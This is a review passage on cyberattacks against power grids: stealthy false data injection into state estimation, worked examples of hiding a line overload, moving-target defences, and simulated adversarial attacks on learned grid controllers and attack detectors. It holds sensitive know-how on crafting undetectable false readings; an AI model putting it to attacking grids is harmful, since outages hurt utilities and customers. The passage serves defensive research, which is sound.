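Suppose a grid has m meters and n unknown quantities that describe its condition. In the simplest model the unknowns are voltage angles, which express how far the alternating voltage at one substation runs ahead of the voltage at another. The difference in angle between the two ends of a line determines how much power flows along it. The model is

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x the list of unknowns and e the measurement errors. H is a table of numbers that depends on which lines are connected and on their electrical properties. The operator has to estimate x from z. Least squares picks the estimate x̂ that makes the sum of squared differences between the readings and the model's predictions as small as possible. If all the meters are equally accurate, the answer is

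x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

The differences that remain, z − Hx̂, are called the residual. Bad-data detection adds up their squares and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Ordinary measurement errors also leave a residual, so the operator sets the threshold according to how many false alarms are tolerable.

Now suppose an attacker adds a list of changes a to the readings, and chooses a = Hc, where c is the error the attacker wants in the estimate. The new estimate is

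(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. The estimate has moved by c, and the test gives the result it would have given without the attack. A lower threshold doesn't help. The test measures only how well the readings agree with one another, and these false readings agree exactly as well as the true ones did.

### Hiding an overload with two meters

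In a simple example, three meters measure x₁, x₂ and the flow on the line between them, x₁ − x₂, in arbitrary units. The true values are 13, 4 and 9. The line is overloaded because its flow of 9 exceeds its limit of 8.

An attacker who changes only the flow reading, from 9 to 6, makes the readings inconsistent, because 13 − 4 is 9. Least squares spreads the disagreement over all three meters. The estimate becomes (12, 5), each reading differs from its fitted value by 1, and the squared residuals sum to 3. The estimated flow is now 7, which is below the limit, so the attack succeeds if the readings pass the test.

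Whether the test catches this attack depends on how accurate the meters are. If their errors have a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 3.84 gives false alarms 5% of the time, and the test would catch this attack only about 41% of the time. Meters four times as accurate would expose it almost every time. A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a control room. If the estimator ran once a minute, it would produce 72 false alarms a day, so operators have good reason to raise the threshold, which would let larger false measurements go undetected. Even when the alarm sounds, the operator can't tell which meter is wrong, because all three residuals are the same size.

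Changing two readings works better for the attacker. If the attacker makes the meters report 10, 4 and 6, the estimate is (10, 4), the estimated flow is 6 and the residual is zero, although the line still carries 9. In the notation above, c = (−3, 0) and a = (−3, 0, −3).

The attack's effect also depends on which two meters the attacker controls. An attacker who controlled only the first two meters could lower both readings by 3 without leaving a residual, but the estimated flow would stay at 9 and the operator would still see the overload. If the utility could guarantee the first two readings, no undetectable attack would be possible, because c would have to be zero.

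### Leverage

In the one-meter attack, lowering the flow reading by 3 lowered the estimated flow by 2. That ratio, 2/3, is the meter's leverage. For the whole grid, the leverages are the diagonal entries of the matrix P = H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ, and each lies between 0 and 1. If the other readings are consistent, a false change δ in a reading with leverage p moves its fitted value by pδ and makes the squared residuals sum to (1 − p)δ². In the one-meter attack, this sum is 1/3 × 9 = 3, as before.

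As p approaches 1, the estimate follows the false reading almost completely and the residual almost disappears. This happens when there are few other meters to check the reading against. Suppose the second meter is out for routine maintenance. The two remaining readings must determine two unknowns, so each has a leverage of 1 and the residual is zero whatever their values. An attacker can now produce an estimate of (13, 7) without an alarm by changing only the flow reading to 6, instead of having to change two meters.

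The leverages add up to n, so their average is n/m. The largest test grid that Liu and colleagues used has 299 unknowns and 1,122 readings, so the average is 0.27. An individual meter's leverage can be far higher. *Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids* (2021) gives two common causes. A meter that records the total power entering the grid at one point has high leverage if many lines meet there, or if those lines have very different impedances. Dorier, Frigo and colleagues (2020) note in *Leverage Point Identification Method for LAV-Based State Estimation* that the standard residual tests fail for high-leverage readings, particularly where there are few redundant meters.

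A high-leverage meter may be accurate, so a utility has to look for such meters before anything goes wrong. *Sensitivity-Based Vulnerability Assessment of State Estimation* (Constante-Flores, Conejo and Wang, 2020) develops a way to find measurements that strongly influence the estimate, are unlikely to trigger an alarm when someone corrupts them, and stay that way as grid conditions change. The paper demonstrates the method on a 4-bus example and a 39-bus model of New England (a bus is a point where lines, generators or loads connect). A utility could use the results to decide where to add a second meter, but an attacker with the same network data could use them to choose a target.

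### What a learned controller adds

The problem described so far affects any controller that relies on a false estimate, whether or not it uses AI. A one-line rule that cuts the flow whenever the estimate exceeds 8 would leave the line overloaded when the estimate is 6, and so would a well-trained neural network. Replacing a learned controller with a conventional one would therefore not remove the problem.

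A learned controller may also have its own weakness to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a controller's input chosen to make its action worse. The simple rule is vulnerable to small changes only near its threshold. If an attacker lowers the estimated flow from 9 to 8.8, the rule still cuts the flow. A neural network's response can change sharply at points that nobody has found in testing, so the same 0.2 might stop it from acting. Conventional software can also be sensitive to small changes. For example, a program that looks for the cheapest generation may shift a hundred megawatts between two plants when their costs differ by a cent, but engineers can usually work out where such jumps occur.

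To separate the two weaknesses, researchers have to give the same false readings to both kinds of controller. Let J be the cost of an action on the real grid, counting overloads and fuel, and let π be the learned controller and u a conventional one. The extra harm from learning is

[J(π(x̂ + c)) − J(π(x̂))] − [J(u(x̂ + c)) − J(u(x̂))]

A study that attacks only the learned controller measures the first bracket, which includes harm that a conventional controller might also have suffered. This matters for the simulated attacks in the next section.

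On a grid, an adversarial perturbation must also fit the physics. Someone attacking an image classifier can change any pixel independently, but the laws of circuits tie meter readings together. In the three-meter example, suppose an attacker adds 1 to the first reading and subtracts 1 from each of the others. These small changes go entirely into the residual, and the squared residual rises to 3. The estimate doesn't move, so a controller that uses it would act exactly as before. Only changes of the form Hc leave the residual unchanged. In the grid with 1,122 readings, they span 299 of the 1,122 independent directions in which an attacker could alter the data. The attacker has to find a perturbation that worsens the controller's action and has this form, or is close enough to it to pass as measurement error.

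*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) describes this as a key difference from attacks on image classifiers. The attacks it studies target a neural network trained to catch false data that passes conventional bad-data detection. An early attack that the paper reviews fooled only the neural network, while later ones also fooled bad-data detection.

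Physical laws protect a controller from false measurements only if someone checks the readings against them. A learned controller that takes readings directly from the meters, without an estimator, is exposed to any perturbation, including those that violate these laws. This is a particular concern on local distribution networks, which often have too few meters for a useful residual test.

### What the attacker must know and reach

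The proof assumes that the attacker knows H and can change every reading that a = Hc requires, and that the grid follows the linear model. Each assumption is hard to meet, but later research has relaxed some of them.

Liu and colleagues found that four meters were enough for an undetectable attack on every grid they tested, from 9 buses to 300. Four are enough because some substations connect to the rest of the grid by a single line, and only four readings depend on the voltage angle at such a substation: the flow at each end of the line, and the power entering the grid at each of the two substations it connects. But this is the easiest attack, and it may not achieve anything useful. Putting a chosen error into the estimate of one chosen unknown took at most ten meters in most cases, and doing the same for ten unknowns took between 55 and 140. An attacker limited to a random 30% of the meters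 could find an undetectable attack about 60% of the time on the 300-bus grid, but only about 10% of the time on the 118-bus grid.

The attack in Poland reached terminal units at 30 or more sites in a day, so access on this scale is possible. But the attackers destroyed the units. False data injection is harder because the devices must keep running and send matching false values for as long as the deception lasts.

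Attackers may be able to learn the network's layout from commercial maps, which the 2009 paper says covered every major North American substation and power line. The journal version, *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), is more cautious. It notes that maintenance and equipment failures often change the network, and that normally only control centres have the current configuration. It adds that experienced operators might notice something odd. That safeguard is lost when a controller works in closed loop. The journal version also shows how an attacker with imperfect knowledge can hide the remaining mismatch within the error that the test tolerates.

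The linear model approximates the flow on a line as proportional to the difference in angle between its ends, while the real flow follows the sine of that difference. When that difference is 30 degrees, a small change in it alters the real flow by only about 87% as much as the linear model predicts. False readings calculated with the linear model would therefore leave a residual in an estimator that uses the full equations. The attacker can avoid this by using the full equations too. If h(x) gives the readings for a grid in condition x, the undetectable change becomes a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂), as Chen and colleagues set out. But this change depends on x̂, so the attacker needs to know how the grid is loaded at that moment as well as how it is connected.

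An attacker may be able to learn much of this from old data. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) trained a neural network on 1,440 sets of past measurements for each of six simulated grids, with 14 to 200 buses. They built the general form of the power-flow equations into the network but gave it no line data. The false measurements it produced passed bad-data detection at least as often as genuine ones should, and passed a learned detector even more often. The paper's proof assumes that the network reproduces every measurement exactly, including noise. It couldn't do that in practice, so the simulations are better evidence than the proof.

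An attacker in those simulations needs no network model but would still need access to the meters. The test attack shifted all the estimated quantities together, which would require changing readings across the whole grid. Xiao and Weng did not try to hide a particular overload. The past measurements may be easier to get than access to the meters, because utilities increasingly send such data to outside companies for analysis, and an attacker could copy it there without entering a control centre.

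### Changing the network to keep attackers out of date

If an attack depends on current knowledge of the grid, an operator can try to make that knowledge go out of date, an approach called moving-target defence. The most studied version uses devices on transmission lines to adjust a line's reactance, which determines how much power flows for a given difference in voltage angle between the line's ends. Utilities mainly use these devices to steer power, so a utility that already has them may need little new hardware.

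Suppose the operator raises the reactance of the line in the three-meter example by 25%, so that the flow becomes 0.8 × (x₁ − x₂). An attacker who doesn't know this still lowers the first reading and the flow reading by 3, but a fall of 3 in x₁ should now lower the flow by only 2.4. The mismatch of 0.6 produces a squared residual of about 0.16. With the same meters and 5% threshold, the test would catch the attack about 7% of the time, barely more often than it raises a false alarm.

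Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids*. A defence is complete if no attack based on outdated knowledge of the network remains as hard to detect as ordinary noise. Completeness is difficult to achieve and doesn't guarantee a high detection rate. Larger changes to the network would help, but the devices that make them can typically alter a line's reactance by only 20% to 50%, according to *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021). The devices also work only on the lines where they are installed.

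Some attacks stay undetected however much the defender changes a line's reactance. If the attacker lowers x₁ and x₂ by the same amount, the flow between them should stay the same at any reactance. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) similarly reports that larger changes hardly reduce the number of independent directions open to a stealthy attacker. Its proposed algorithm therefore focuses on choosing which lines to change.

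Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, found that this defence can't guarantee detection if the changes are random, and that changes which do work may noticeably raise operating costs because they push power away from its cheapest routes. The 2019 analysis cites more encouraging results from a 14-bus grid, where altering five lines by up to 20% cut losses from 3.51 to 3.35 megawatts. These findings are compatible because the settings that save power are not necessarily the ones that expose an attack, and losses are only part of the cost of running a grid.

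Attackers can also adapt: they may notice that the grid has changed and wait until they have learned the new settings. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, suggest that hourly changes may be frequent enough, but warn that software which always picks the best setting will repeat earlier settings when similar conditions return. They instead trained a generative model to propose many good settings, so that operators can vary their choice and can still find a workable setting when some devices are being used to steer power.

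Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to learned detectors by replacing one neural network with a changing pool of them, since a perturbation that evades one network may not evade the rest. In simulations, the pool detected up to 94.2% of adversarial attacks, and more than 99% when the operator also made moderate changes to line reactance.

*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the labels on the measurements without changing the network. A computer that collects data from high-speed sensors swaps their identities before sending the readings on, and the control centre restores the order. An attacker who tries to falsify one sensor's reading in transit will often change another's instead, which turns carefully matched changes into scattered errors that bad-data detection can flag. A program trained by reinforcement learning selects which sensors to shuffle and how the control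 centre should restore each one, either with a secret number it shares with the collecting computer or by predicting what the sensor should read.

With shuffling, fewer than 3% of the false readings both reached their target and escaped detection on simulated grids of 14, 57 and 118 buses. Even without shuffling, only 31% did so on the 14-bus grid, so these attacks were much easier to catch than the perfect ones in the 2009 proof.

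Haider and colleagues then trained a second program to attack the defence. The share of stealthy attacks stayed below 2.6%, but the error in the recovered readings at the targeted sensors grew by as much as 2.6 times, and on the 57-bus grid it reached 58%. For a grid controller, that error matters more than the low rate of stealthy attacks, because flagging a false reading helps only if the control centre can replace it with a value close to the true one.

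The secret number is another weak point. An older version of the method relied on it entirely. In that version, with 20% of the sensors shuffled, an attacker who stole the number raised the stealthy share to 46%, which is worse than having no defence. When the control centre tried to restore the order, it put false readings back where the attacker wanted them. ROAM's second method of restoring the order limits the damage in principle, but the trained program still used the secret number for about 88% of the shuffled sensors on two of the three grids. Haider and colleagues have not yet measured how well the combined system works after the number is stolen.

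The defence also ran in real time on a simulated 118-bus grid with 18 virtual sensors and one physical one, where it neutralised 290 of 342 attacked data frames, or 85%. However, shuffling seems unlikely to help if an attacker alters a reading before it reaches the computer that swaps the labels. The computer then swaps the false reading's label like any other, and the control centre puts the reading back in its proper place. The attackers in Poland had that kind of access, because they took over terminal units in the substations.

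## Simulated attacks on learned controllers and the models that feed them

Algebra shows that an attacker can use false data injection to shift the state estimate without raising an alarm, but not how badly a learned controller would then act or whether a conventional one would do better. Researchers test this in simulation because nobody would allow it on a live grid. Their results range from almost no effect to a blackout within the hour, and much of that variation comes from how they set up the tests.

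### Grid2Op and the contests

Several of the controllers in these studies come from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of contests started by RTE, France's transmission operator. Entrants train a program to operate a simulated transmission grid through changing demand, maintenance and storm damage. The contests run on Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that researchers also use to attack the controllers afterwards.

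Each step in Grid2Op represents five minutes. The controller receives the flows, demands, generator outputs and connections, and can then change a generator's output or rearrange a substation. Every substation has two busbars, which are the conductors that lines and generators connect to. Moving a line from one busbar to the other changes the routes power can take, much as switching a line on or off does. A run ends when the grid blacks out or the scenario finishes. Scenarios often last 864 steps, or three days.

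One contest grid, part of a standard 118-bus test network, has 36 substations and 59 lines, which allow about 2 × 10²¹ arrangements, too many to test a controller in all of them. The contest controllers act in closed loop. No public document describes a controller doing this on a real transmission grid, so the contest controllers are stand-ins for systems that utilities may one day use.

### Cutting the lines around a controller

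An attacker can make a learned controller fail by changing the grid or by changing the controller's data. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a program to attack the grid by disconnecting lines while a contest-winning controller ran it. The attacker could disconnect one line every 50 steps, a little over four hours, chosen from about a sixth of the lines. It trained against the actual controller, with full access to the controller's internal parameters.

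The table gives the average time before a blackout. The KAIST and PARL agents each won an L2RPN contest in 2020.

| Controller and grid | No attack | Random line cuts | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST agent, 14-bus grid | 68 hours | 29 hours | 13 hours |
| KAIST agent, part of 118-bus grid | 62 hours | 4.6 hours | 2.9 hours |
| PARL agent, another part of 118-bus grid | 72 hours (the maximum) | 8.7 hours | 35 minutes |

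The trained attacker usually caused a blackout on the two larger grids by cutting a single line, but it needed several cuts on the 14-bus grid. Random cuts alone lowered the controllers' scores by more than 70% on all three grids. For the KAIST agent on the larger grid, choosing the line well gained the attacker less than two hours over a random choice, so most of the harm there came from losing any line at all. The PARL agent coped better with random cuts but had weak points that the trained attacker found.

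This attack reaches only conventional equipment. The attacker opens a breaker, as the intruders in Ukraine did, and the learned controller fails to cope even though its data are accurate. Pan and colleagues don't report how a conventional controller fares after the same lines are cut, so their results don't show that learning caused the failure. They also had to remove some lines from the attacker's list because losing any one of them blacked out the grid at once. Operators of real transmission grids constantly check that the system could survive the loss of any major line, so a single open breaker should do much less damage there than in these simulations.

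An attack program trained against the KAIST agent also cut the survival of the Nanyang agent, another contest entry, from 451 steps to 98, although it had never trained against that agent. It had apparently learned which lines matter to the grid, and those are the same whichever controller is running. Keeping a controller's code secret would therefore offer little protection. An attacker trained against a weak controller did much less harm, and the KAIST agent survived 444 steps against it.

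Contest results were also a poor guide to robustness. On a scale where a controller that does nothing scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100, the KAIST agent scored 47.9 without an attack, compared with 2.7 for the Nanyang agent. Under the strongest attack, the KAIST agent scored −82, lower than the Nanyang agent's −65.

### Falsifying what the controller sees

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) changed only the controllers' inputs, not the grid. Their attacker could not see inside the controller, but could submit inputs and use the outputs to work out which changes, each within 5%, would distort its actions most.

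Their voltage-control experiment is valuable because it included a conventional controller, which plans ahead using simplified equations for the grid. On a 39-bus grid without an attack, that controller scored −1.41 and one of the learned controllers scored −1.42. (Scores further below zero mean more energy losses, overloads and voltage violations.) False readings lowered the conventional controller's score by 1.03 points, to −2.44, and the learned controller's by 6.79 points, to −8.21. By the formula for extra harm given earlier, 5.76 points, or about 85% of the learned controller's loss, came from its own sensitivity. Random errors of the same size lowered its score by only 0.80 points.

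This is the best evidence among these studies that learning adds a weakness of its own, but the learned controller's results varied widely from one test sample to the next. It is also unclear whether Chen and colleagues designed new false readings for the conventional controller. If they reused readings designed to fool the learned one, the comparison overstates how well the conventional one resists attack.

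The paper's most striking result, a line overloaded for more than eight hours in a day, comes from a toy grid with six buses. The false readings led the controller to charge a battery during peak demand instead of discharging it. Since the attack could shift readings by only 5%, it could not have hidden a large overload from an operator or relay monitoring the line.

The same study attacked a controller on the L2RPN line-switching task and cut its average survival from 18 steps to 5. But even without the attack, the controller lasted only an hour and a half out of a possible three days. A similar type of controller in the tests by Pan and colleagues scored −80.5 with no attacker, well below the score for doing nothing. Attacks on controllers this poor are weak evidence of what would happen to one that a utility might install.

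Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a stronger controller, the curriculum agent, on Grid2Op's 14-bus grid. They wanted measures that regulators could use, because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI to be robust but doesn't say how to measure it. They define robustness as keeping performance up during a disturbance and resilience as recovering afterwards. Three programs disturbed the controller's inputs while the grid itself stayed untouched:

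- One imitated ordinary faults by making readings go missing or drift for about half an hour at a time.
- One searched at every step for the most damaging small changes, much as Chen and colleagues had done, but with a limit of 10% instead of 5%.
- One used reinforcement learning to decide when to strike and how.

The step-by-step search did little harm. The controller kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time, and the attack changed fewer than two of its actions per thousand steps. Ordinary faults also did little harm, unless a new one began at every step. But the trained attacker pushed both reward and survival time below 30% of normal. After its attacks, the grid took an average of 1,057 steps, or nearly four days, to recover from its largest deviation from normal to its smallest, compared with about a day with ordinary faults.

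This controller would have passed a test that used only the step-by-step search. Timing seems to matter a lot, perhaps because a wrong action does much more harm when several lines are near their limits than on a quiet night. However, the trained attacker could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, which a simple check on plausible values would catch. Tjhay and colleagues don't separate the harm done by these replacements from the harm done by subtle changes, so an attacker who made only subtle changes might do less harm. They also intend such a controller to advise a human dispatcher, who might reject some of the bad actions that the simulation carried out.

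### Turning a battery against the grid

In a load-altering attack, the attacker changes how much power customers draw. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) describes a simulated attempt to cause one by misleading the learned controller of a building's battery. The simulation, CityLearn, used recorded weather and electricity data from California. Without an attack, the controller cut the building's electricity use to 88% of what it would have been with no controller.

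The attack changed about 99% of the controller's actions, yet electricity use rose only to between 91% and 93%. Most of the changed actions, such as charging slightly faster, were nearly as good as the originals, so counting them would badly overstate the attack's effect.

Next the researchers made the attack aim for the worst possible action each hour. Electricity use rose to 3.27 times the level with no controller, but the false data were obvious, with temperature readings off by several degrees every time. As a compromise, the bifurcation method of the title pushes the controller only towards the opposite of the action it would otherwise take, such as discharging instead of charging. With each input off by at most 5% of its range, this method reversed 96% of the decisions of a controller that could choose any charging rate, and raised electricity use to 1.24 times the no-controller level.

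To see how well the attack worked when it had to stay hidden, the researchers reduced the changes to 3% or less and compared the false data with the real data statistically. Electricity use still rose by nearly 10%, and the false values looked genuine. But the same statistical test clearly distinguished the false data by its changes from one hour to the next. A defender would find the attack harder to detect than the researchers did, because the defender would not have the true readings for comparison.

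An attacker without access to the controller's parameters can record its inputs and actions, train an imitation, and develop the attack on that. This worked, but it required larger errors than an attack with access to the parameters. Wiping out the controller's savings took errors of about 6% when the controller could choose any charging rate, and about 13% when it was limited to 20 fixed rates. Errors above 3% were statistically detectable.

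The experiment modelled a single battery, so it does not show that a grid would fail. Broda-Milian and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of the Polish grid in which an attacker controlling less than 5% of demand could, with the right timing, start a cascade of failures. An attacker would have to mislead a great many battery controllers to reach that share. Taking over an aggregator's platform would be more direct and would not require fooling any AI.

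### What adversarial training improves and what it costs

The usual remedy is adversarial training, which exposes the controller to attacks while it learns. Pan and colleagues trained the KAIST agent for 100 rounds normally, then for 100 more against their line-cutting attacker. The retrained agent completed every three-day scenario when nobody attacked, which it had not done before. Under attack, it lasted 333 steps, up from 46, but the grid still blacked out after 28 hours. Training against random line cuts did not help against the trained attacker, and the agent lasted only 24 steps.

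The result may also overstate how well the defence works, because the attacking program stayed fixed while the controller learned. Pan and colleagues left it to later work to train the two in turn, which would let the attacker adapt too.

After adversarial training, the building's battery controller lost less performance when attacked, but it used more electricity the rest of the time. Under some attacks it still used more in total than the original controller. Broda-Milian and colleagues advise against adversarial training for this task, though they think it could suit a large storage plant, where an attack could affect the whole grid. Limiting the controller to 20 fixed charging rates worked better, reducing the effect of the attack by about three-quarters with almost no loss of performance.

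The difference plausibly comes from what the controller learns in training. Practising against an attacker that cuts lines teaches it to cope with outages, which also happen in storms, whereas practising against falsified readings teaches it to trust its readings less, even though they are usually true.

The latest of these studies, *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026), doesn't fit that explanation neatly. Its controller sets inverters, batteries, capacitors and transformer taps once an hour on a 123-bus local distribution network with 20 solar installations. The attacker knows the controller's parameters and can shift voltage readings by up to 0.1, which apparently means 10% of normal voltage. The real voltage is supposed to stay within 5% of normal.

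In 50 simulated days, the ordinary controller allowed 650 voltage violations without an attack. An attack that calculates its changes in one step raised the number to 3,000, and one that refines them over 20 steps raised it to 5,437, or about 4.5 an hour. Training the controller against the 20-step attack eliminated violations under both attacks, while training it against the one-step attack still left 257 under the 20-step attack. Retraining also slightly improved the controller's score on days without an attack.

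That improvement may be due more to the original controller's poor performance than to the training method. Even without attacks, the controller let voltages go out of range about once every two hours, so any further training could have helped it a lot. A controller that started out well tuned might lose some performance from the same training, as the battery controller did.

The training also had drawbacks. It needed more computation, and the hardened controller made about 40% more equipment adjustments per hour under the simple attack than under the refined one it had practised against. Frequent switching wears out transformer taps and capacitors, so an attacker could do some harm even while every voltage stayed within limits. Chung and Zhang don't give the number of adjustments for the original controller, so the overall increase is unknown. They also tested only attacks that follow the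 slope of the controller's own calculations. The curriculum agent withstood an attack of that general type but failed badly against an attacker that had learned when to strike, so the voltage controller's zero violations do not mean it is safe from a trained attacker.

The table sets out one main result from each controller study.

| Study | Grid and controller | Attacker's access | Baseline | Measured harm |
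|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Part of 118-bus grid; KAIST agent | Cuts lines; knows the controller | Random cuts: blackout after 55 steps | Blackout after 35 steps, against 738 with no attack |
| Chen and colleagues | 39-bus grid; learned voltage controller | Alters readings by up to 5%; can query the controller | Conventional controller: score fell from −1.41 to −2.44 | Score fell from −1.42 to −8.21 |
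| Tjhay and colleagues | 14-bus grid; curriculum agent | Alters readings; trained when to strike | Ordinary faults: mostly above 90% of normal | Reward and survival below 30% of normal |
| Broda-Milian and colleagues | One building's battery; learned charging controller | Alters most inputs by up to 3%; knows the controller | Controller with 20 fixed rates: about 3% more electricity | Nearly 10% more electricity |
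| Chung and Zhang | 123-bus local network; learned voltage controller | Alters voltage readings by up to 0.1; knows the controller | No attack: 650 violations | 5,437 violations |

### Forecasts and stability models

A controller often acts on the output of other models, and an attacker can target those models too. The attack on the building's battery controller falsified both the live readings it received and the forecasts of weather and electricity prices up to 24 hours ahead. The study doesn't show how much harm the false forecasts did by themselves. *HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about attack detectors, cites earlier work in which small changes to input data made renewable-energy forecasts less accurate.

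A less accurate forecast does not necessarily harm the grid. Suppose an operator expects a peak of 40 gigawatts tomorrow and holds 1.5 gigawatts in reserve. An attack that lowers the forecast by 2% leaves the operator 0.8 gigawatts short, which the reserve covers at some expense. If an error in the weather forecast also means that demand is another gigawatt higher than expected, the shortfall exceeds the reserve by 0.3 gigawatts. Forecast error alone doesn't show which of these outcomes an attack would cause. To find out, researchers would have to run the false forecast through the scheduling of power stations and count the customers who lost supply.

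Models that assess voltage stability leave much less time for correction. After a short circuit, such a model uses the first moments of voltage data to predict whether voltages across the area will recover or collapse, within tens of milliseconds to several seconds. An operator could use the prediction to trigger emergency disconnections. If an attacker made a collapse look like a recovery, the disconnections would come too late. The opposite error would disconnect customers unnecessarily.

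Li, Zhang and Li (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems*, developed a model of this kind on a 39-bus grid and considered attackers who alter or block the data from high-speed sensors. Some attackers know the model's parameters, while others must develop their attacks on a substitute model. The researchers combined these attacks during training and added artificial examples of rare faults, since a model trained on very few voltage collapses may fail to recognise one even without an attack. They report that this made the model more robust. As with controllers, however, training on a known set of attacks may not protect the model against different ones.

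### Attack detectors and the design of the test

Utilities can also train models to recognise attacks, and attackers can try to fool those models. Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, compared eight types of detector and found that the way a test is set up could determine its result. They scored detectors from 0 to 1, counting missed attacks and false alarms equally for both classes of data, so that guessing scores about 0.5.

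The best detector's score depended heavily on how the researchers divided the data. The main dataset comes in 15 files, in which neighbouring rows are nearly identical. If researchers pick test rows at random, almost half of them have a near-copy in the training data. The detector scored 0.905 with this kind of split, but 0.594, barely better than guessing, when the researchers kept whole files back for testing. Other studies had used the same flawed kind of split and reported accuracies of around 0.9 on this dataset.

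The results also depended on whether the attack was designed for the detector being tested. One detector, which ran on a simulated quantum computer, still scored 0.52 when the researchers reused an attack designed for a different model. An attack designed for this detector lowered its score from 0.56 to 0.01, meaning it got nearly every answer wrong. If the researchers had tested only the reused attack, this detector would have looked like the most robust of the eight.

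The most important result for grid control comes from simulated 14-bus and 118-bus grids, where the researchers could run a bad-data test alongside the trained detectors. The test flagged every perturbation that was inconsistent with the physics of power flow, including random noise, regardless of size, but it flagged physically consistent perturbations no more often than it flagged genuine data.

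This casts doubt on the assumption in the controller studies that small changes escape detection. Chen and colleagues assumed that changes within 5% would do so, and Tjhay and colleagues took their 10% limit from earlier work that made a similar claim. But bad-data detection can catch even a small change if the meters are accurate, and the meters that Islam and Shihavuddin simulated had typical errors of about 1%. The harm measured in the controller studies is therefore probably greater than a transmission grid would suffer if it checked its data before the controller used them. The measured harm may be about right for a local network with too few meters for such checks.

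Keeping attacks consistent with the physics also limited them. A consistent attack designed for a neural network no longer worked on detectors built from decision trees at the larger size of change, and at the smaller size it kept between a fifth and a third of its effect. Decision trees are still vulnerable, because on the 118-bus grid an attack designed for one type of tree model worked on others. Consistent attacks designed for the neural network itself lowered its score from at least 0.988 to 0.30, slightly worse than if it had given the same answer every time.

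An attacker may not need to reach many devices. In the main dataset, the researchers altered the readings of a single relay and recalculated every value that depends on them. A consistency check flagged less than 1% of the altered rows, and two of the detectors did worse than guessing, whichever of the four relays the attacker chose.

A single score also doesn't show what staff would see. The researchers set detectors to raise false alarms on about 1% of normal data, then attacked them. Three detectors began to flag more than 90% of normal data, and staff would probably have switched them off. Another raised few alarms and caught only 1% of attacks. Staff would at least notice the flood of false alarms, but the lack of alarms would look like normal operation.

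One adversarial training method greatly improved a detector's score under attack. Without an attack, however, the hardened detector scored about the same in eight of ten runs as a detector that gives the same answer for every input, which is hard to fool but useless in practice.

In a November 2026 study, Ren and colleagues examined what an attacker can do with limited information. The attacker disconnects or damages lines, blocks the readings from that area, and then falsifies a few readings from neighbouring substations so that a trained detector points to the wrong lines. The attacker knows the local network and has old records of the detector's outputs, but can't see inside the detector or query it. The attacker uses those records to train an imitation detector, which agreed with the real one on 88% of lines on a 30-bus grid and 89% on a 118-bus grid.

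Before the attack, the detector found every damaged line in only 258 of 1,000 test cases on the smaller grid and 408 of 1,000 on the larger. The attack altered at most nine readings, each by no more than 25%, and made the detector miss at least one damaged line in 74% of those cases on the smaller grid and 46% on the larger, or about 190 of the 1,000 test cases on each grid. Random changes of the same kind caused a miss in about a quarter of those same cases, which suggests the detector was already fragile.

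These results look worse for the defender than those of Islam and Shihavuddin, whose attacks often failed to carry over from one model to another, but the two studies tested different things. Ren and colleagues limited the number and size of the changes and did not require them to satisfy the power-flow equations. In Islam and Shihavuddin's experiments, a bad-data test caught every change of that sort. But blocking an area's readings leaves fewer meters to contradict the false readings and gives the remaining meters more leverage. The attacker's imitation and the real detector were also both neural networks, which probably helped the attack carry over. Ren and colleagues recommend checking the detector's inputs against the power-flow equations and hiding its confidence scores from attackers, who use them to train the imitation.

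### Poisoned training data and tests with real equipment

An attacker who corrupts the training data doesn't have to touch the live readings. Islam and Shihavuddin tested a simple version of this on attack detectors by randomly reversing up to 20% of the training labels, so that some attacks were labeled "normal" and some normal data were labeled as attacks. Average scores changed by no more than 0.03, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the detectors scored only about 0.6 or less to begin with. A real attacker would also choose which labels to reverse. The results don't apply to a controller that trains in a simulator built from corrupted network records, where the danger is a wrong model of the grid rather than wrong labels.

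Software-only tests also assume that a false reading arrives exactly as the attacker intended and that equipment carries out every command immediately. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real relays, sensors or controllers to a simulated grid, so that delays, noise and the devices' own protection affect the result. These effects could limit an attack, since a relay might trip a line before a controller acting on false readings could overload it for eight hours. They could also help an attack, since ordinary noise might hide a false reading that stands out in a clean simulation. The attack on voltage controllers took up to half a second to calculate each set of false readings, which is fast enough for decisions every five minutes but not for equipment that responds in a tenth of a second.

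The main dataset that Islam and Shihavuddin used partly shows how simulation differs from real equipment, because researchers recorded it on a hardware-in-the-loop testbed with two generators, two lines and four relays. Detectors that scored 0.99 on the purely simulated grids scored less than 0.6 on new files from the testbed. The real equipment can't account for the whole drop, since the testbed recordings also cover a wider range of attacks and ordinary faults. The relays were real, but Islam and Shihavuddin altered the recordings afterwards in software, so no relay responded to the changes that fooled the detectors.

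## Red-team tests of language-model operators

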